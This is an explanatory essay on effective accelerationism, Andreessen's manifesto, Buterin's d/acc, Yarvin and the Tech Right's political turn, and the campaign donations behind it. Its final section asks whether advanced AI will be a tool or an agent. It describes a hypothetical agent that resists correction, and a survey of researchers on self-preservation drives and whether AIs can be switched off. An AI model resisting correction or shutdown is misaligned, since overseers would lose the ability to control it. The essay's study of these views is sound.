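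Verdon measures progress on the Kardashev scale, which the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev devised in 1964 to classify hypothetical alien civilisations by the power they use. In Carl Sagan's later version, a civilisation that uses P watts scores (log₁₀ P − 6) ÷ 10. Humanity uses roughly 20 trillion watts and scores about 0.73, and each further tenth of a point requires ten times as much power. Verdon prefers this scale to counting pleasure and pain, which he regards as noisy signals of whether an organism will persist. He argues that energy is an objective measure, and that anyone who maximises pleasure will end up with slot machines and drugs.

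Energy use can be measured objectively, but so can mass, and a civilisation isn't better for being heavier. Energy use tends to accompany prosperity because people use energy to do things they value. A family that replaces its old light bulbs with LEDs uses less power and is no worse off. Verdon's own work at Extropic likewise aims to get more computing out of each watt. He told one of Hsu's colleagues that the "ultimate good" is a civilisation's total intelligence, which he calculates by multiplying its watts by its intelligence per watt, so energy is only one of the inputs.

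None of this implies that anyone ought to do anything, because, as David Hume pointed out in the eighteenth century, facts alone don't yield a duty without a premise about what is good. Verdon and Bayeslord move from facts to duty by asking people to follow the "will of the universe", but their terms change in the process. They first describe matter converting energy into entropy, which is a physical quantity, and later describe civilisations converting energy into "utility", which depends on what somebody wants. A commenter on the notes imagined a doctor who refuses to treat a woman's cancer because the universe wills that her nutrients return to the soil. A commenter on *the slow death of the accelerationist*, a 2026 LessWrong post, argues that altruists and regulators are also part of nature, so e/acc cannot dismiss them as unnatural without explaining where they came from.

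Verdon's slogan "accelerate or die" avoids this difficulty if taken as practical advice, because it then assumes only that people want to preserve something. Whatever that is, those who refuse new technology will lose out to those who adopt it. The advice is sensible for a company, but it works for humanity as a whole only if AI leaves intact what people wanted to preserve.

One thing they might want to preserve is consciousness. Machines could surpass people and spread across the galaxy without feeling anything, leaving nobody to enjoy what they achieved. Verdon and Bayeslord see no need to worry about such "zombie" intelligence, because they expect conscious systems to outcompete it. They posit that consciousness arises naturally once intelligence passes a certain scale. But selection acts on what a system does and the resources it uses. An unconscious machine that plans as well as a conscious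 one is at no disadvantage, and if consciousness takes extra energy, the unconscious machine will win. The corporations that Verdon and Bayeslord count as organisms already compete successfully without, as far as anyone knows, having feelings.

### Who would hold the brake

The accelerationists have a stronger argument when they ask who would enforce a halt. Hsu and Verdon reason that if even one country keeps building, it will overtake the rest, so a halt requires an authority that can inspect every powerful computer on Earth. Such an authority would attract people who want power. If it also kept the only advanced AI for itself, it could manipulate the public at will, and elections would mean little. The treaty Yudkowsky and Soares propose, with a threshold of eight chips, would indeed need very intrusive inspection.

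Verdon thinks the greatest danger is a wide gap in AI ability between one institution and everyone else. He wants developers to publish their models and the law to protect AI's speech and private ownership of computing power. Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024) presents the protection for ownership as a "Second Amendment for AI", after the constitutional right to bear arms.

His argument is strong against a worldwide halt but much weaker against a law that requires companies to test their models. He has softened his position slightly. He told Hsu's colleagues that some AI regulation might be acceptable if it resembled a central bank setting a single interest rate, but that having none is best for now.

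Verdon also thinks that fear of AI is self-fulfilling. Land's group called a fiction that makes itself real a "hyperstition", and Verdon accuses the people he calls doomers of practising it. One of his examples is a company that trains its model for cyberattacks and then runs into trouble with the government over it. He is partly right, since warnings about superintelligence helped to persuade several founders of AI companies that it was worth building. But this is a poor reason to stop looking for dangers, because calculating how a bridge might collapse does not make it collapse.

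### Andreessen's economic argument

Marc Andreessen's 5,200-word "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", published on 16 October 2023, lists Beff Jezos, Bayeslord and Land among the "patron saints" of techno-optimism, but its main argument is ordinary economics and does not rely on thermodynamics. Andreessen argues that an economy can grow by adding people, using more natural resources or improving its technology. Because populations in rich countries are levelling off and resources are limited, he concludes that lasting growth must come from technology. He considers markets the best way to develop it because they reward whoever solves a problem and use knowledge that no central planner has. He cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that innovators capture only about 2 per cent of the value their inventions create, leaving the rest to everyone else. In his view, AI would make intelligence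 cheap, cheap energy would power it, and each would help to produce more of the other. Jones (2023) reports in *Marc Andreessen just dropped a ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’* that he imagines 50 billion people living on Earth and then settling other planets.

If AI will cure diseases, then slowing it down lets people die, and Andreessen calls such deaths "a form of murder". He gives no figures, but suppose that advanced AI would prevent a third of the roughly 60 million deaths that occur each year. Delaying it by a year would then let 20 million people die. With eight billion people alive, the same delay would still save more people than it let die if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than a quarter of a percentage point. It would save no one if nobody learned anything about safety in that time. Andreessen is right that caution leads to deaths, but judging whether it would save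 more people than it kills requires an estimate of the extinction risk, and he dismisses that risk.

Marc Andreessen could point to nuclear power, which he compared with AI in Andreessen and Ellis (2025), *AI and Accelerationism with Marc Andreessen*. Fear of reactors kept coal plants running, and coal smoke has killed far more people than reactor accidents have. But those accidents also did much to create the fear, so an industry that wants the public to let it grow quickly has good reason to avoid a disaster.

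The manifesto also lists enemies, which Andreessen says are bad ideas and not bad people. He names existential risk, sustainability, social responsibility, tech ethics, trust and safety, the precautionary principle and risk management. Risk management is an odd target for an investor, though its inclusion reflects how venture capital works. A fund can lose no more than it put into a start-up, while one great success may cover the losses from all its failures, so it has reason to take many risks. No such limit applies to a technology that might harm people who never invested in it. Nordhaus's estimate has the same weakness when used to defend the market, because companies that capture little of the good they do may also pay for little of the harm.

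Critics disagreed about how much of the document to reject. The statistician Nate Silver counted about 108 claims in it and agreed with 84 per cent of them, but not with its treatment of existential risk from AI. The physicist Mark Buchanan, also an optimist about technology, thought it ignored the side effects that every technology has. Others noticed that Andreessen had adapted a passage from the Futurist manifesto of Filippo Marinetti, who later co-wrote the manifesto of Italian Fascism. The borrowing reflects his taste but has no bearing on whether technology causes growth. *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto' is both political and utopian, despite his denials* (Meyer, 2023) disputed how Andreessen described his project. Meyer was right at least about the politics, since many of the enemies Andreessen named are principles that governments write into law, and he backed Trump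 the following year.

### Whether machines should replace people

Opponents often accuse accelerationists of welcoming human extinction. Land comes closest to this, having written in the 1990s that "nothing human makes it out of the near-future." He thought that human wishes had little to do with it, because nobody was in control. In a 2017 essay quoted by Blaze Media, he remarks that "thinking takes time" and suggests that people are running out of it.

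Verdon wants something milder, though he promises people little. The 2022 notes profess "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", and he calls himself a post-humanist in them. When Hsu asked what he would say to people who want humans to remain in charge, he described several futures. Humans who stay as they are will gradually lose out and disappear. Others may use AI to redesign their genes, or merge with machines, and some machines will have no tie to humanity. He expects all of this to happen and is "at peace with all these paths". He also said people need not leave their brains behind, and he hopes for a symbiosis in which people and machines serve each other's interests. He doesn't call for human extinction, but he wouldn't slow development to prevent it.

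Verdon compares the wish to keep humans at the centre with the old belief that the Sun goes round the Earth. The comparison fails because astronomers could correct that belief as a factual mistake, and people who want their grandchildren to exist haven't made one. Many rationalists would be content with non-biological descendants, but they ask whether those descendants would care about anything that people care about. Verdon's measures of energy and persistence can't settle that question.

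Andreessen appears to want no succession. In his manifesto, humans are the "apex predator", "the lightning works for us", and the 50 billion inhabitants of his future are people. The wider movement had even less of a common view. *the slow death of the accelerationist* describes founders of business-software companies, far-right posters and venture capitalists, all with "e/acc" in their profiles and united mainly by rebellion. DT Next's *The Automation Race*, a reprint of Kevin Roose's reporting from December 2023, quotes one of the founders, who wanted an ideology in which "the engineers and builders are heroes", a wish that requires no opinion on post-humanism.

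Philosophers who take Land seriously tend to think that his Californian admirers have misread him. Vincent Lê argues in *The No-Human Future* (2026) that people who expect acceleration to bring near-paradise have misunderstood it as badly as the white supremacists have. Palladium's *Make Yourself Human Again* (2023) calls Land the sharpest accelerationist and looks for an answer to him that preserves human agency. Reza Negarestani goes further in Triple Ampersand's *Rational Inhumanism Vs Landian Anti-Philosophy* (2025), a deliberately impolite attack on positions whose own terms make them immune to reasons. His complaint fits the claim that acceleration is inevitable, because a believer can dismiss every objection as a futile human reaction.

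### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, who founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, offered a middle position in "My techno-optimism" in late 2023. He agrees with Andreessen that technology has done enormous good and that delaying it does harm, but he thinks the direction of technology matters as much as its speed. He argues that some inventions make attack easier and others defence, and that societies where defence is easy tend to be freer and more peaceful. He therefore wants people to speed up defensive inventions, such as vaccines and clean indoor air against pandemics, software provably free of certain flaws, and tools that help the public spot falsehoods without a central censor. He calls this d/acc, where the d stands for "defensive" and "decentralised".

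80,000 Hours, a careers organisation close to effective altruism, noted with surprise that both Andreessen and a prominent account warning of extinction had shared the essay approvingly. The essay addressed fears held by each side. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, discussed with Buterin whether people's views on regulating AI depend less on AI than on whether they fear anarchy or totalitarianism more. Verdon plainly fears totalitarianism more and Yudkowsky fears a loss of control, while Buterin tries to guard against both.

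The two kinds of technology are hard to tell apart. A program that finds flaws in software helps whoever runs it first, and research towards a vaccine may also show how to make a virus worse. Defence can also be slower, since an attacker needs only one flaw while defenders must repair millions of machines. Defences such as air filters would not stop an AI system that could outthink the people who installed them. Buterin has acknowledged that defence may not be enough. In a follow-up essay of January 2025 he favoured making users, and possibly developers, legally liable for harm. If that proved too weak, he would support the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 per cent or more for a year or two, which few accelerationists would accept.

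Buterin and Verdon debated the question in a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* in March 2026. In the programme notes, e/acc means pushing ahead as fast as possible, and d/acc means accelerating with more care to avoid concentrated power and loss of control. Both men favour open source and decentralisation, but they disagree about whether anyone can steer acceleration or should slow it down.

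### What e/acc amounts to in 2026

According to the LessWrong post, the movement peaked in the summer of 2024 and was mostly dead by 2026, when it was hardly mentioned on Twitter or the popular technology podcasts. The post says it declined because believing in AI no longer set anyone apart once everyone could see that AI mattered, and because the public had come to associate AI with lost jobs and mediocre products. The commenter who asked about altruists and regulators suggests that e/acc faded because it had won. The movement wanted a technology industry free to build, and it largely got one under Trump.

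The post overstates the silence. Andreessen Horowitz reissued *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz* (2023) on 1 January 2026, and in April it reissued the Buterin debate as *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026). Verdon still runs Extropic and still argues in public. He gave the Manifold interview at Lighthaven, the rationalists' venue in Berkeley, and said he hoped to change minds there. But this activity comes from two men and an investment firm's podcasts, which do not amount to much of a movement. E/acc has nothing like the effective altruists' grant-makers or training programmes, and there seems to be no survey of how many followers it has left.

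"We won," Verdon told Hsu's colleagues, "at least for now." He said he broadly supports the Trump administration and approves of its AI policy so far. His claim to have caused that policy is hard to check. Investors already had lobbyists and commercial reasons to oppose regulation before anyone had heard of Beff Jezos. E/acc added a moral vocabulary in which building quickly is a virtue and caution is a vice, and Andreessen used it.

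The same vocabulary now appears in much larger undertakings. Maréchal (2026), in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, describes the June stock-market listing of SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and AI company. A major part of its pitch to investors was that the industry is close to creating AGI or superintelligence. Maréchal considers such beliefs cult-like and alarming. Verdon is delighted by the pitch, which included a plan for vast numbers of satellites to gather solar energy for computing, and called it "straight up e/acc gospel". The pitch does resemble e/acc, but Musk was planning to settle Mars two decades before e/acc existed.

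## The Tech Right: what it wants and why it formed

The Tech Right is an alliance with a political party, unlike accelerationism, which is a theory of progress that anyone can hold without joining one. The name became common after the political commentator Richard Hanania published a sympathetic essay, *Understanding the Tech Right*, in 2023. He described founders and investors who accept inequality, as conservatives tend to, and welcome change, as liberals tend to. He thought this combination led them to favour free markets, though they also wanted government money for advanced research and a harder line on crime than most libertarians do. Unlike many conservatives, they supported legal immigration and cared little for tradition. They admired America as the one country still able to do great things.

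Hanania proposed the name "Tech Right" to replace TESCREAL, an acronym critics had coined for a much wider group that included rationalists and effective altruists. He saw nothing inherently right-wing in worrying about existential risk, and he wrote that some of the Tech Right found the warnings about AI persuasive. The group had not yet attached itself to Trump. Musk, David Sacks and Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale were then backing Ron DeSantis.

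He also said the group believes that biology largely determines how individuals and groups fare in life. His account is poor evidence of what founders in general think, because he relied on their public statements and on founders he happened to know, and he holds the belief himself. In August 2023 HuffPost revealed that he had once written for white-nationalist sites under a pseudonym. He has disowned those writings.

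Hanania had hoped that clever founders would make conservatives smarter. A week before the 2024 election, he complained in *The Catturd to Silicon Valley Billionaire Pipeline Must Be Broken* (Hanania, 2024) that "being in right-wing circles makes even the smartest people dumber", because businessmen who supported Trump kept falling for fake news and conspiracy theories on X. He had seen signs of this earlier. His 2023 essay describes a friend in biotechnology who dismissed conservative hostility to stem-cell research and gene editing, and worried instead about bans that liberals might one day impose. Hanania criticised the group's judgement but did not give up its programme.

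### The programme

Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz published *The Little Tech Agenda*, the investors' version of that programme, on 5 July 2024. It calls bad government policy the greatest threat to start-ups, or "Little Tech". They argue that a dominant company will protect its position through regulatory capture, lobbying for rules that it can afford to follow and a new rival can't. With fewer rivals, they say, productivity grows more slowly and living standards stagnate. Politics then becomes a contest in which one group can gain only at another's expense.

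The argument is respectable, and economists have found many rules that protect existing firms. But the productivity slowdown that Andreessen and Horowitz cite began in the 1970s, so the policies they wanted to reverse in 2024 can't have caused it.

More specifically, they accused regulators of investigating and threatening blockchain companies, and of pressing banks to drop start-ups the regulators disliked. Letters that the crypto exchange Coinbase later obtained under freedom-of-information law show that a federal bank regulator asked banks to pause crypto business in 2022 and 2023. This supports part of the accusation, though several large crypto firms were failing at the time, which gave a bank regulator reason to be careful.

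Andreessen and Horowitz also objected when regulators stopped big companies from buying small ones. Investors in a start-up often get their money back by selling it, so blocking sales makes start-ups less attractive to fund. But these sales also let Big Tech absorb its future competitors, which Andreessen and Horowitz warn against elsewhere in their agenda.

The tax complaint was about Biden's proposed 25 per cent minimum tax on households worth more than $100 million, which would have counted gains on assets they hadn't sold. A founder whose shares rose by $100 million on paper could have owed up to $25 million without receiving any cash. Andreessen and Horowitz wrote that such a tax would "absolutely kill" start-ups and venture capital. They exaggerated, since the proposal let people whose wealth was hard to sell postpone payment in return for a charge.

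The agenda also called for more nuclear power, automated factories in America, lighter regulation of health care and housing, more high-skilled immigration, and government help for American technology companies abroad. Horowitz and Andreessen promised to judge politicians only on these matters, regardless of party. Eleven days later, in *Trump Vs. Biden* (2024), they compared the two candidates on crypto, AI and tax, and endorsed Trump. That autumn, Horowitz said he and his wife would also donate to groups supporting Kamala Harris.

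The political scientist Dave Karpf (2024) pointed out in *The “Little Tech Agenda” is Just Self-Serving Nonsense* that the firm had already put nearly $50 million into political committees. Most of it went to Fairshake, a crypto super PAC that spent $10 million against the Democrat Katie Porter in a primary. A firm that manages tens of billions of dollars is an unlikely representative of small companies that can't afford lobbyists, though its financial interest in a policy doesn't make the policy wrong.

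The firm calls the more patriotic part of this programme "American Dynamism". Katherine Boyle, one of its partners, argued in early 2022 that start-ups should take on national problems that the government handles slowly or badly. In 2024 the firm announced a $600 million fund for companies in defence, aerospace, manufacturing and similar fields.

Defence is the clearest example of the argument. Under a traditional "cost-plus" contract, the government repays a company's costs and adds a fee, so the company has little reason to keep costs down. The newer firms prefer to develop a product with their investors' money and sell it at a fixed price, so the investors bear the loss if it fails. This approach suits drones and software, which can have many buyers, better than nuclear submarines, which have only one. It also leaves the state dependent on a few private suppliers, as Ukraine found when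 its army relied on Musk's Starlink satellites for communications.

Members of the Tech Right also want to reduce the influence of institutions they call "woke", a hostile term for commitment to progressive ideas about race and gender. They object that diversity programmes weaken hiring on merit and that political campaigns at work distract companies from their business. Brian Armstrong, the head of Coinbase, banned such campaigning in 2020 and offered severance pay to employees who disagreed. About 60 people, or 5 per cent of the staff, took it.

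The Tech Right wants the state to be a customer and ally of American companies in particular, so it needs political allies in office. Andreessen's earlier "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" listed none of the government contracts or trade help in the later agenda. Verdon, too, would rather the state stayed out of AI, and his measure of progress doesn't favour any country.

### Thiel, Yarvin and the other currents

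The most radical ideas associated with the Tech Right come from a small circle around Peter Thiel. In 2009 Thiel wrote, "I no longer believe that freedom and democracy are compatible." He had encountered a more systematic version of that view through Curtis Yarvin, a programmer who began blogging as "Mencius Moldbug" in 2007. Thiel's investment firm later put money into Yarvin's software company. Yarvin's school of thought is called neoreaction, and Land's "The Dark Enlightenment" is largely a commentary on it.

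Yarvin argues that elected politicians don't really govern America. Universities and the press, he says, decide which opinions are respectable, and civil servants and judges then act on those opinions whoever wins the election. He calls this informal network "the Cathedral". Nobody has to coordinate it, because ideas that give professors and journalists more influence tend to spread among them. He concludes that voters cannot reform the system and that a single executive should replace it. The state would become a company, with shareholders who could dismiss the chief executive and residents who could leave if they disliked the service.

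His description is partly true, since permanent officials do outlast elected ones and educated professionals do lean left. But Trump's victories are hard to explain if the Cathedral controls what the public may think, and the Supreme Court's decision to end the constitutional right to abortion is even harder. His proposed cure has a more serious problem, because ordinary companies behave tolerably only when courts can punish them and customers can go elsewhere. A company that owned the courts and the army would face neither check, and its chief executive could ignore the shareholders. Yarvin suggested cryptographic locks that would let shareholders disable the army's weapons, but then nothing would check whoever controlled the locks. Scott Alexander's long 2013 rebuttal disputed the neoreactionaries' claims that monarchies had been safer and more stable than democracies.

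Yarvin has influence, but it is easy to overstate. In 2021, JD Vance cited him when suggesting that Trump should fire mid-level civil servants and replace them with loyalists. According to The Washington Post's *How billionaires took over American politics* (2025), Thiel gave $15 million to support his former employee Blake Masters, who lost Arizona's 2022 Senate race. Thiel also gave a similar sum to support Vance, who won in Ohio. There is no good evidence that most of the Tech Right wants to abolish elections. Its donors have spent hundreds of millions of dollars trying to win them, which suggests they think elections matter.

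Investors such as Andreessen, Horowitz and Sacks have more ordinary aims, which a friendly Congress could meet. Most of these aims appear in the Little Tech Agenda.

The defence founders care most about military strength. Palmer Luckey left Facebook in 2017 after a controversy over his donation to a pro-Trump group, and founded the weapons company Anduril the same year. Alex Karp, the chief executive of Palantir, donated to Democrats for years and supported Biden in 2024, but he agreed with Luckey that Silicon Valley had a duty to arm the West. This part of the programme therefore didn't originally depend on Trump.

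Elon Musk shares some of these aims but has his own concerns, among them settling Mars, birth rates, illegal immigration and what he calls the "woke mind virus". He also disagreed with the investors about AI. In 2024 he supported California's SB 1047, a bill to make developers of the largest models guard against catastrophe, which Andreessen Horowitz fought. After running the administration's cost-cutting effort, he fell out with Trump in 2025 and said he had "done enough" political spending. *Elon Musk quietly becomes biggest known donor in midterm contests* (Colvin, 2026) reported that the two men had since reconciled. Because Musk gives so much more than anyone else, a change in his views can look like a change across the whole industry.

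### Founders, workers and billionaires

The best evidence of founders' politics before the turn is the survey that American Affairs cited, conducted in the last week of February 2017. For *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites* (2018), Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra drew names at random from Crunchbase, a database of technology companies, and tried to reach 4,245 founders and chief executives. They received 691 responses, or 16 per cent, and excluded 88 from people who were neither citizens nor residents of the United States. The typical respondent's company had raised well over $1 million. For comparison, they surveyed 1,152 party donors and 1,636 members of the public. They registered their predictions before collecting the data.

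In the 2016 election, 75.2 per cent of these founders supported Hillary Clinton and 8.8 per cent supported Trump. Consistent with that choice, they favoured higher taxes on the rich, but 74 per cent wanted labour unions to have less influence, compared with 18 per cent of Democratic donors. On a combined scale of attitudes to regulation, the founders were to the right of ordinary Republicans and close to Republican donors.

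Self-interest does not fully account for that gap. Broockman and colleagues found that the founders were about as hostile to regulating other industries as to regulating technology. Computer-science students at Stanford already shared many of the founders' views, while biology students did not. The survey under-represents people whose companies had failed. We can also learn little from it about billionaires, who supply most of the political money but are too few to show up in a sample of 600.

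Silicon Valley's voters moved towards Trump no more than other Californians did. Biden won more than 72 per cent of the vote in Santa Clara County in 2020, according to The New York Review of Books. Fortune (2025) reported that almost seven in ten voters there opposed Trump in 2024. Trump gained about 8 points in the county, but he gained about as much across California, so there is no sign of a separate shift among people who live near technology companies.

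Employees mostly stayed with the Democrats as well. The Hill's *Tech workers’ political donations overwhelmingly skew Democratic* describes an analysis of some 125,000 donations by workers at five large technology companies in 2018. Democrats received 23 per cent and Republicans 1 per cent, and most of the rest went to groups the analysts counted as non-partisan. The Information's *Follow the Money* reported a slight move to the right among workers at four big companies in 2022. But in the 2024 cycle, about 80 per cent of donations from the communications and electronics sector still went to Democrats, according to Wall Street Journal figures quoted in Political Wire's *Democrats Try to Halt Silicon Valley’s Swing to the Right* (2025).

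The gap was widest at the largest firms. Fox Business' *Tech heavyweights and rank-and-file divided on Trump vs Harris* reported that Alphabet's employees gave Harris's campaign over $2.16 million, almost 40 times what they gave Trump's. The ratio was about 12 to one at Microsoft and nine to one at Amazon. Semafor's *Elon Musk’s employees don’t share his politics* reported that even workers at X, Tesla and SpaceX donated overwhelmingly to Democrats, while Musk was spending more than $75 million to support Republicans.

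Figures for 2026 are less complete. Transformer's *$274,451 in individual donations to AI-related political spending organizations* lists Google employees' donations to selected campaigns in which AI is an issue. Democrats received 93 per cent, and more than half the total went to Scott Wiener and Alex Bores, two state legislators who wrote AI safety laws. The choice of campaigns affects those percentages, but they show no sign of a shift to the right.

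Reilly Steel used political donations to estimate the views of 97,469 directors and executives at 9,005 American companies. The share who were conservative fell from about half in 2001 to 35 per cent in 2022, and technology was among the industries that moved considerably to the left. He later extended the data through 2024 and found that the shift to the left had levelled off but not reversed. Chief executives were the most conservative group. When Steel counted dollars instead of people, the average donation still leaned right because conservatives gave more.

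Donations from the very rich did swing toward Republicans. The Washington Post found that billionaires from technology and finance gave about $186 million more to Democrats than to Republicans in 2020, and about $509 million more to Republicans than to Democrats in 2024. Musk alone gave $294 million to Republicans. The Post leaves unclear whether the $509 million includes his donations, but if it does, removing them would still leave a Republican lead of about $215 million. Because the totals combine technology with finance, we can't tell from them how far technology billionaires shifted on their own.

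Many rich technologists remained Democrats. In 2024, Sacks held a $12 million fundraiser for Trump, and Musk, Andreessen and Horowitz then endorsed him. But Netflix's co-founder Reed Hastings gave $7 million to support Harris that year. Fortune (2024) reported that the former Meta executive Sheryl Sandberg and the investor Ron Conway also endorsed her.

The largest donors leaned further towards Republicans in 2026. Lake (2026), in *Money usually wins elections*, cites an analysis by the progressive group Americans for Tax Fairness of the $433 million that billionaires had given by 1 March. About 79 per cent went to Republicans and conservative groups, compared with 70 per cent of the top families' giving in 2024. By October, 14 of the 20 largest donors were backing only or almost only Republicans, according to CNBC figures in Political Wire's *Midterm Megadonors Favor Republicans* (2026).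 These figures cover donors from every industry. Brunet (2026), in *Big Changes to Makeup of the Biggest Midterm Donors*, found that crypto had become more prominent among the top 40 donors and that organised labour had dropped out.

Musk again outspent everyone else. He had given more than $442 million by mid-October, according to Political Wire's *Elon Musk Pours Another $76 Million to Boost GOP* (2026). By August, Citation Needed's *Beneficiaries* had tracked $423 million from the crypto and AI industries combined.

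### Why they turned

Any explanation therefore has to account for a change that came mostly after 2020, affected a minority of very rich people, and left most of their employees' politics unchanged.

Business grievances fit well with when the Tech Right formed. The economist Noah Smith argues in Noahpinion's *Understanding the new Tech Right* that taxes and regulation hardly seemed to matter while technology companies' valuations were soaring in 2019 and 2021. Valuations collapsed in 2022, just as Biden's regulators were challenging crypto and big mergers, and costs that investors had ignored became hard to bear.

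According to the Brennan Center's *Money in Politics Roundup* (2025), Andreessen and Horowitz gave $70 million to crypto super PACs in the 2024 cycle and $7 million to a pro-Trump group. Fairshake, which received much of the crypto money, spent $40 million to elect a Republican senator in Ohio and $10 million each on Democrats in Michigan and Arizona. The industry was spending to win a policy, and party seems to have been secondary. In the tracker's 2026 figures, only $42 million of the $183 million assigned to Trump came from sources that Citation Needed classes as AI, which leaves roughly three-quarters to crypto.

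Antitrust is a weaker part of this explanation. Trump's administration brought the first big monopoly cases against Google and Facebook in late 2020, so an executive who disliked such cases had little reason to prefer him. Business interests also don't explain why investors who had asked for more skilled immigrants stayed loyal after Trump put a $100,000 fee on new H-1B visas in September 2025. Nor do they explain why Thiel backed Trump in 2016, when Democrats were still on good terms with the industry.

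Many on the Tech Right say instead that their own employees and the wider culture drove them away. Hanania describes independent-minded founders who ignored politics until liberal institutions became, in his view, irrational about race and gender and then about Covid. Employees did clash with management. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, and the company let the contract lapse. To a founder who believes in arming the West, that looked like junior staff deciding national security policy.

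Staff activism was probably not the main reason some tech leaders turned to Trump. If it were, the companies with the most activism should have produced the most Trump donors. Google had the best-known protests, but its leaders did not campaign with Musk, while Andreessen Horowitz, whose founders backed Trump, is an investment firm with a fairly small staff. Bosses' resentment should also have faded as they regained control. Musk cut about 80 per cent of Twitter's workforce after buying it in 2022, and layoffs elsewhere made protest riskier, yet his political spending then rose enormously.

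John Ganz, who has written a history of the American right in the 1990s, explains the turn by class interest. In his view, owners came to see assertive employees, unions and taxes as one threat to their control, and allied with a party that would protect that control. This explains the gap between bosses and workers well, and also why 74 per cent of founders wanted weaker unions. It explains the timing much less well, because the same class gave more to Democrats in 2020 and the founders in the 2017 survey wanted to pay more tax. A long-standing interest can explain a change only if something made it more urgent, so Ganz's account is incomplete without the business grievances or the workplace conflicts.

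Farrell traces the Tech Right to the collapse of an older political settlement. For roughly two decades, Democrats largely left technology companies alone, and the companies' founders supported liberal causes and presented the internet as a force for democracy. Then many Democrats came to see the companies as monopolies that spread falsehoods, and many founders decided they were getting nothing for their support. Andreessen gave a similar history in a January 2025 interview with the New York Times, calling the old arrangement "the Deal" and accusing Democrats of breaking it.

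That explanation accounts for both the timing and the bitterness, and it doesn't require everybody to have changed their opinions. Founders had disagreed with Democrats about regulation since at least 2017, when one of the survey's three researchers asked in Crooked Timber's *Silicon Valley Liberal-tarians* whether they would use that disagreement to change the party from inside or leave it. But if the settlement collapsed for the whole industry, far more people in it should have left the party. Most founders, executives and engineers seem to have stayed, and Farrell's account does not predict which ones would leave, or that they would support Trump rather than give up on politics.

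Becca Lewis, a researcher at Stanford, rejects the idea that Silicon Valley was ever simply liberal. In the Guardian in January 2025, she traced the Tech Right to the 1990s and people such as George Gilder, an opponent of feminism who became a celebrated prophet of the internet economy and an ally of the Republican leader Newt Gingrich. Thiel and Sacks fit her account. In 1995 they published *The Diversity Myth*, an attack on multiculturalism at Stanford that closely resembles their later complaints about woke institutions. But her account doesn't explain the converts. Andreessen endorsed Clinton in 2016, and Musk said he had usually voted for Democrats. Lewis shows where the right-wing arguments came from, but something else must have led men who had long ignored them to adopt them.

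The most plausible account combines several of these explanations. Founders already disliked regulation, and Biden's policies and the 2022 crash gave them a stronger financial reason to act on that dislike. Thiel's circle already had an ideology and political contacts to offer them, and quarrels with employees and journalists made leaving the Democrats easier. These causes don't explain why some founders left and others stayed. With so few donors involved, personal experience may matter as much as any general cause. Musk, for example, resented the Biden White House for leaving Tesla out of an electric-vehicle event in 2021.

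Some executives simply backed whoever held power or looked likely to win it. Sam Altman of OpenAI used to give mainly to Democrats. The Brennan Center records that after Trump's victory he gave $1 million to the inauguration, and another company he co-founded gave $5 million to the main pro-Trump super PAC. Semafor's *How Trump won, and Biden lost, part of Silicon Valley* (2024) notes that the big pledges of summer 2024 came just after the attempt on Trump's life and his choice of Vance, when his chances looked good. Such donors may return to the Democrats when the party recovers. Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Seeks to Bolster Democratic Ties Ahead of 2026 Election* (2025) reports that in September 2025 a trade group with funding from Apple and Google was already starting a project to repair relations with the party before the midterms.

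Musk, by contrast, had given $158 million to the super PAC defending Republican Senate candidates by October 2026, when the party, according to Colvin, was expecting heavy losses. A donor who only wanted to be on the winning side would have kept his money, but conviction isn't the only other possible motive. SpaceX sells rocket launches to the government, and Trump will remain president until January 2029 whichever party wins Congress.

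## Will advanced AI be a tool or an agent?

The camps' politics depend partly on whether advanced AI remains a tool or becomes an agent with aims of its own. If it remains a tool, its owners will decide what it does, and the main political problem is who those owners are. An agent may act against its owners, and it won't be safe merely because Americans built it or because everyone has a copy.

The word "agent" has a weaker and a stronger sense. A language model by itself only predicts text. To make an agent in the weaker sense, engineers give the model an objective and run it in a loop. The model proposes an action, such as a computer command, other software carries it out, and the model reads the result and proposes the next action. Companies already sell agents of this kind. Yudkowsky fears an agent in the stronger sense, which would keep pursuing a goal that nobody meant to give it and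 resist correction. Building the weaker kind doesn't prove that the stronger kind will follow, though a system that works for days without supervision has more opportunity to do damage.

### What AI researchers believe

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts his p(doom) at 99 per cent, while Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, puts his below 1 per cent. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) looked for the beliefs behind such differences by emailing a survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Of these, 111 (about 10 per cent) responded. Field defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists, a stricter definition than usual.

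The answers formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a "controllable tool" tended to think future systems would have no goals of their own, people could switch them off, and talk of catastrophe was overblown. They also wanted AGI sooner. People who saw AI as an "uncontrollable agent" expected it to develop drives towards self-preservation and control, and thought researchers should worry about catastrophe. The table gives each group's average agreement, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

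| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation and control drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
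| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Safety researchers differ most from the others over whether the risks are overstated and whether an off switch will work. They differ much less over whether self-preservation drives will emerge, although that belief distinguishes the view of AI as an agent from the view of AI as a tool more clearly than any other in the list. Industry respondents leaned towards agreeing that future systems would have no drives, but also that drives would emerge, so either the group was divided or many of its members had no settled view. The two clusters of beliefs are therefore tendencies, and many people hold some beliefs from each.

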